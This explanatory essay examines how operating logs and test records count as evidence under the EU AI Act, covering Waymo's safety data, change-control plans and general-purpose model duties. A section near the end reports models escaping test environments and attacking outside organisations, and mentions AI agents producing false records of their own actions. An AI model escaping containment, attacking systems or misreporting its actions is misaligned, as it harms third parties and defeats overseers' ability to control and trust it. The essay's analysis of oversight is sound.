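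Even a successful claim replaces only part of the assessment. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, says in an explanation reprinted on a help page from the automation equipment maker Omron that operating history can replace the rules on avoiding design faults, but not the rules on how the system must behave once it detects a fault. If the new conditions differ in any way from the old ones, the user has to show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are still unlikely enough.

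The limits are tighter for software. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification on reusing existing software, allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. At SIL 2, a safety function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 100 demands. By the 3/n rule, 300 demands without a failure would be enough to show this, so the difficulty at this level is meeting the conditions for the claim, not collecting enough demands.

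Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical attempt to rely on logs without meeting those conditions. A client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, well above the 30 million needed at 95% confidence. The logs are still not sufficient evidence, because an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started. Each period from start-up to shut-down is therefore a single, very long input. Almost none of these inputs will occur again, and the client cannot show that future ones will follow the same pattern. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has the same problem, while a tool that scores each CV afresh comes much closer to meeting the condition.

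### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes one of the most detailed operating records of any AI system. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (about three, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers).

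The design addresses several of the problems above. Waymo's crash data come from reports that US law requires, which cover even minor contact. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction.

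In three cities Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes at all, so the 3/n rule applies directly:

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper bound on serious-injury crashes, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's Los Angeles record is strong evidence of an improvement, and its Austin record only just supports one. In Atlanta, its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, but that does not yet show that they are safer than human drivers.

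Outside researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS president concluded that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

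Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers has substantial limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the average human driver far too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair answer if the question is whether the cars reduce harm, but an assessor might want to know whether they are as safe as a careful driver.

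The IIHS could study only Waymo because no other company had made its mileage available. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and a company with a poor record has little reason to do the same, so the published records will tend to be the good ones. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that patchy national data make accurate comparisons difficult. Researchers also had to read the crash descriptions one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

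Even so, Waymo's driving record is about as good as operating evidence gets, because crashes are hard to overlook, the law requires companies to report them, and police records supply a benchmark. A CV-screening tool has none of these advantages. Yet Waymo does not treat the record as a substitute for assessment. Before a new software release goes on the road, the company uses a safety case, a structured argument with test results, to decide whether the release is "safe enough". It uses the driving record afterwards to check whether that process works.

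### Changes agreed in advance

The AI Act does not let a good record replace the first assessment, but it can spare a provider some later ones. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

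Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider" at the initial assessment and the technical documentation describes them. Article 3's definition of substantial modification seems to treat planned updates to systems that do not learn by themselves the same way.

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool plans to retrain it every three months on recent applications. The documentation could state that a new version goes live only if it ranks a fixed set of test applications at least as accurately as the old one and keeps the gap between men's and women's scores within a set limit. It could also require the provider to restore the old version if recruiters' overrides double within a month. Logs would then show whether the provider followed the plan. But the plan would no longer cover the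 tool if the provider let it reject applicants without a recruiter, because it would then be making decisions instead of advising recruiters.

The weakness is that the CV tool's provider writes the plan, assesses it and later decides whether a change falls within it. If the plan says only "improve performance over time", the provider could treat almost any change as covered until an authority objects. The provider of a face-recognition system certified under Annex VII, by contrast, has to tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.

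The United States has a more developed version for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications**, which should be specific enough to test.
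- **A modification protocol**, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The manufacturer of the stroke software might plan to extend it to a new make of scanner and promise to release the update only if the updated software detects at least 95% of strokes in 500 new scans of stroke patients. The FDA sees the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The AI Act gives similar weight to a plan made in advance, but for most Annex III systems no outsider has to read the plan.

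Under both laws, new evidence is used to approve changes to a system that has already passed an assessment. The initial assessment still determines which changes can safely be left to the provider.

### Certificates that depend on live data

Some proposals would make approval depend continuously on how a system performs. Jacobs and colleagues, who want surveillance of AI systems in operation, cite ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary standard for conformity assessment. Under that standard, surveillance is necessary when the thing assessed changes over time or users need continuing proof. Its purpose is to keep an earlier finding valid, so someone must have made that finding first. Annex VII already provides for periodic audits, but they may be months apart.

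Kaptein and colleagues make a more radical case for AI agents. They argue that because an agent can take different steps each time it does the same task, there is no single behaviour to verify before release. They propose software outside the agent that checks each planned step against everything the agent has done so far. For example, it might block an email to an outside address if the agent had earlier opened a confidential file. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three writers work for a company in this field.

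Their argument works for rules that depend on a sequence of steps, but testing before release is still useful because a random system can have a stable failure rate. If an agent does a task 3,000 times in a realistic test without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate for that task, at 95% confidence, even if no two runs were alike.

Cloud computing offers a working model of continuous certification. EU-SEC, an EU-funded project that ended in 2019, developed and piloted a scheme in which software checks a cloud service against measurable targets at fixed intervals. A service that misses a target can lose its certificate before the next audit. This suits questions whose answers a program can look up, such as whether stored files are encrypted, but the fairness of a hiring score can't be checked that way.

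The FDA's Software Precertification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, is a closer parallel to AI. The FDA planned to appraise how a company develops software, review its products more quickly and then monitor their performance on the market. In its final report, the FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach under its existing legal powers. The pilot therefore produced little evidence on whether live monitoring would have identified a bad device that a normal review would have stopped.

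### Earlier detection, and who pays for it

The best argument for live data is speed. Suppose a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day starts to fail once in 1,000 decisions. If monitoring detects every failure, it has a 95% chance of detecting one within three days. An annual audit would take place, on average, six months after the problem began, when there would have been about 180 failures.

A certificate that depends on a number also gives the provider a reason to make that number look better, for example by choosing when the count begins. If a system fails on average once in 5,000 uses, a log of a million uses has a nearly 40% chance of containing at least one run of 30,000 without a failure. When monitoring catches every failure, a run that long supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which is half the system's true rate. A provider that presented only that run would therefore seem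 to have proved that the system is more reliable than it is. Agreeing on the start date and the number of uses with an outsider beforehand prevents this.

A provider can also redefine failure by recording a wrong output as a user's mistake or leaving out cases that it considers outside the intended purpose. Some exclusions are legitimate. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police data it uses for comparison leave them out too. It also publishes its rules and the list of crashes, so others can check how the exclusions affect the results. An AI provider that holds the only copy of its log could exclude cases without anyone else knowing. Where outcomes exist, an independent body could collect them, as joint registries do for hip implants, which would remove much of the need to rely on the provider's records.

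Neither remedy helps the people who use the system first. If a provider could sell an untested system and earn approval based on its first 30,000 uses, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would expose about 30 people to failures before the trial ended. Monitoring would probably stop the trial sooner, but only after someone had been harmed. A person rejected for a job may never learn that her case was used as evidence.

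A trial that hides the system's output from the people making the decisions avoids this exposure. The stroke software could process 30,000 scans this way before any doctor relied on it. Such a trial measures the software's own errors well, but it cannot show whether doctors will trust the software too much once they see its results. The provider would therefore still need to release it in stages, starting with a few hospitals, and stop if the failure rate reached a limit set in advance.

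## What do logs count for with general-purpose AI models?

A CV-screening tool has one job, so an assessor can at least ask whether it does that job well enough. Many such tools now run on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own systems. The AI Act has separate rules for GPAI models, and none of those rules leads to a certificate.

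Under the definitions in Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, conformity assessment and the CE marking apply to AI systems, so a general-purpose AI model on its own can have neither. Article 12 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not require a model to have a logging function.

### What providers of models must record

Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give companies that build on the model a less detailed set of documents. This set must explain the model's capabilities and limitations, but the list of minimum contents does not include evaluation results. Most open-source models are exempt from both requirements.

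Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents
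- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Most of the resulting records are tool outputs, such as benchmark scores and transcripts of attempted attacks. Runtime logs matter mainly after an incident, when the provider has to reconstruct what the model did.

### The code of practice

The GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific commitments. Four of the ten commitments in its safety and security chapter produce most of the evidence:

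| Commitment | What the provider records | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| **3: Risk analysis** | Model evaluations, some of them by independent outsiders, and monitoring after release | The results go into the model report |
| **7: Model reports** | Why the provider considers the risk acceptable, with evaluation results and samples | The AI Office receives the report, normally by the time of release |
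| **9: Serious incidents** | The chain of events, the model's part in it and the response | The AI Office receives a first report within 2 to 15 days; the provider keeps the file for at least five years |
| **10: Documentation** | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | The provider keeps them for at least ten years after release and hands them over on request |

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The code's incident commitment also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, with a five-day deadline for the first report.

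Commitment 7 comes closest to requiring logs as evidence before release. For each relevant evaluation, the model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Five is a small number. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of its test runs. The chance that five random runs include at least one of these is:

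1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

The AI Office would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance, and the code lets it ask for more. But the provider draws the sample. It would be safer for the provider to first commit to the full set of runs, for example by sending the AI Office a hash of it, and for the AI Office then to choose which runs to read.

Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find the provider's evidence inadequate. A provider that has not signed the code has to show compliance by other means. A harmonised standard for models would give the presumption, but none exists yet.

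Providers submit notifications and other documents to the AI Office through the EU SEND platform, which the European Commission says ensures their integrity and authenticity. This protection begins when the provider uploads a file, so it does not prevent a provider from leaving out its worst test run.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

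According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code, and the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Article does not mention logs, but the full record of a test run would qualify as such information.

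Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. One possible trigger is a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The appointed experts can get access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These evaluations are the nearest equivalent to a notified body's own tests under Annex VII, but they aren't required before the model goes on sale.

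The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. Providing incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can also lead to a fine. This gives a provider a reason not to select five favourable transcripts and present them as a random sample, though it could be fined for this only if someone discovered it.

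The Commission soon used the first of these powers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models.

### Two escapes from test environments

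Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first serious test of these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies but said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break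 out of. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

Citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December, neither company faced formal proceedings or a fine under the Act over the incidents.

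It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market", and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a GPAI model supports their argument, because it leaves out models that a company uses for research or development before release.

There are several arguments on the other side. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know a model they are developing will fall in the systemic-risk class, so at least one duty can begin before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Finally, the exclusion covers only testing before release, so it would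 be hard to apply to a model already on the market when the company tested it.

A less persuasive argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act's scope. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, so the agents' escape doesn't qualify, even though they reached real computers.

The companies' reading of the exclusion seems better for a model that never reached the market. If they later release the model, the exclusion still protects the testing, but nothing in its wording prevents the Commission from using the test records to judge whether they assessed the released model's risks properly. A breakout from the test environment in June, for example, is relevant to a model report in September.

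These incidents also left evidence that the two companies do not control. An organisation whose servers an agent attacked may have its own record of the connections, which the Commission could compare with the company's log of the test. This would be useful because AI agents have produced false records of their own actions. The comparison would not show why the agent acted as it did or when staff first noticed. For that, the Commission depends largely on the companies.

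### When a firm rents its model

Most companies that build high-risk systems do not train their own large models. Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool sends each application to another company's model and receives a score and an explanation. The tool's provider is still responsible for showing that the tool conforms, but part of the record is on the other company's servers.

| Record | Who holds it | Can the CV firm see it? |
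|---|---|---|
| Application, instructions sent to the model, score returned | CV firm | Yes |
| Recruiter's final decision | Employer or CV firm | Yes, if the contract allows |
| Exact version of the model and any filters around it | Model provider | Only as far as the model provider reports it |
| The model's reasoning before it answered | Model provider, if it keeps it | Sometimes, or only as a summary |
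| Full evaluation results | Model provider; AI Office on request | Only by agreement, unless published |
| Similar failures at other customers | Model provider, if customers report them | Only by agreement |

Article 25 is meant to help the firm obtain what it needs, and the July amendment strengthened it in two places. The rewritten paragraph 2 applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general office chatbot to rank job applicants. That company becomes the provider. The chatbot's original provider must give it documentation sufficient to assess compliance, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and provide targeted technical access for testing and validation. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, perhaps in a single sentence in the terms of use, that its system is not to be changed into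 a high-risk one.

The CV firm buys a model rather than a finished system, so paragraph 4 applies. It requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the paragraph's list of systems, tools, services, components and processes. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover suppliers of open-source GPAI models. A breach of either paragraph can now lead to a fine, with the same maximum as for model providers. These duties start on the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

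Paragraph 4 does not repeat the list in paragraph 2. The firm can argue that known failure modes are obviously "necessary information", but it has to convince a much larger company of this in a negotiation. The model provider can also decline to supply customers in recruitment. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which would help small firms more than large ones. A firm that suspects a model provider of breaking the rules can complain to the AI Office, which opened a channel for such firms in August.

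Even a generous contract would leave gaps in the CV firm's evidence. The firm is unlikely to see other customers' conversations, for good privacy reasons, so it cannot check whether the model has failed elsewhere. It usually cannot inspect the training data either. The AI Act also sets no minimum period for the model provider to keep records of the firm's requests. If the two companies have agreed that the provider will delete requests immediately, which protects applicants' data, nobody can later check the firm's log against the provider's copy.

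An unannounced change to the model is the gap that matters most for conformity, because the firm assessed its tool with the old version. The firm can watch for changes by sending the model the same 200 test applications every week. Suppose the old version normally gives the expected recommendation on 90% of them, or 180. If the results are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2

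A week with only 164 expected recommendations would be nearly four standard deviations below normal, so chance would be a poor explanation. The firm could tell from the log that something had changed and roughly when, but it would have to ask the model provider what had changed. If the change affected the tool's compliance and was not part of the original plan, the firm might need a new conformity assessment for a modification it did not make. A contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice before a change is therefore more useful to the firm than a large archive of logs.

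### When the model's provider also sells the system

Under amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. The article leaves several kinds of system with national authorities, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The corrosion monitor and the stroke software would therefore stay under national supervision, while a CV-screening tool that a company such as OpenAI built on its own model would move to the AI Office. The AI Office would also supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

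This clearly helps with evidence, because the same office can demand both the tool's logs and the model's test records, and so can trace a bad score on the recruiter's screen back to a weakness the company already knew about. Its powers over these systems are also more specific than its powers over models. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy data and ask staff to explain it. It can also order a company to keep "all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for assessing compliance.

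That last power would have helped in the lead poisoning case, where automatic deletion kept erasing logs while the investigation began. However, it is useful only if the AI Office acts quickly. If a national authority suspects a problem, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, while providers may delete some logs after six months. The AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, but the ordinary logs may have been deleted long before then. Articles 91 to 93, which govern the models themselves, contain no equally explicit power to stop deletion.

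Supervision is also divided, because an employer that uses the tool normally remains under its national authority rather than the AI Office. For application 58213, the AI Office could obtain the provider's log but would need the national authority's help to find out from the employer who R-17 was.

Recital 35 of the amendment makes the Commission responsible for assessing these systems before sale if they need a third-party assessment. This role applies to very few products because, among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can require a third party, and the rule for companies' own models excludes regulated products. It would cover, for example, an emotion-recognition system that a company built on its own model.

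Under Article 75(1e), the Commission also "shall entrust" the tests and assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly.

This is a modest improvement on the usual arrangement, under which the provider picks the notified body. The provider still funds the assessment, but a body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission, so it has less incentive to please the provider. The text does not specify how the Commission will choose among bodies, and a provider could regain some influence if only one is qualified.

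### Should outsiders have to assess the models?

The AI Act could have required a third party to approve the most capable models before release. One argument for this is that many systems depend on each model. If a model underrates applicants with foreign qualifications, the fault may appear in dozens of hiring tools at once, and none of their providers can examine the model properly. The alternative is to rely largely on the developer's own tests. The AI Office's assessment of the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic also supports third-party approval, since both companies had good reason to cooperate but did not volunteer enough information.

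There are also serious objections to certifying general-purpose models. A conformity assessment needs requirements that a product can pass or fail, and nobody has agreed on a pass mark for a model that writes poems, code and medical summaries. The model's risks also depend heavily on the systems around it. A certificate could go out of date within weeks if the provider updates the model. When the EU tightened the rules for medical devices, notified bodies fell years behind despite decades of experience with those products. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies can test the newest models well, and some of those would need access to secrets that are themselves a security risk. If customers stopped checking models for themselves, a weak certificate could be worse than none.

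The product-safety cases support outside examination more clearly than they support certificates. PIP had certificates, but an auditor could have exposed it by comparing two sets of figures. A measurement that Volkswagen had not arranged exposed that company. For a model, the equivalent would be evaluators whom the provider did not choose, who select which test runs to read and can repeat some of them. They would also have to check the tools that produced the scores, since automated judges can be badly wrong.

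The code of practice generally requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, but the provider appoints them and can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. Article 92 lets the Commission choose its own experts, but only once it has a reason to investigate. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the AI Office has asked for expert advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means evaluations by outsiders working inside a company, where they could see the original logs instead of a selection.

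Such evaluations need staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's employees worked on AI safety. More than 30 companies have since received requests for information. If each replied with a few thousand test transcripts, the AI Office would need software to read most of them.
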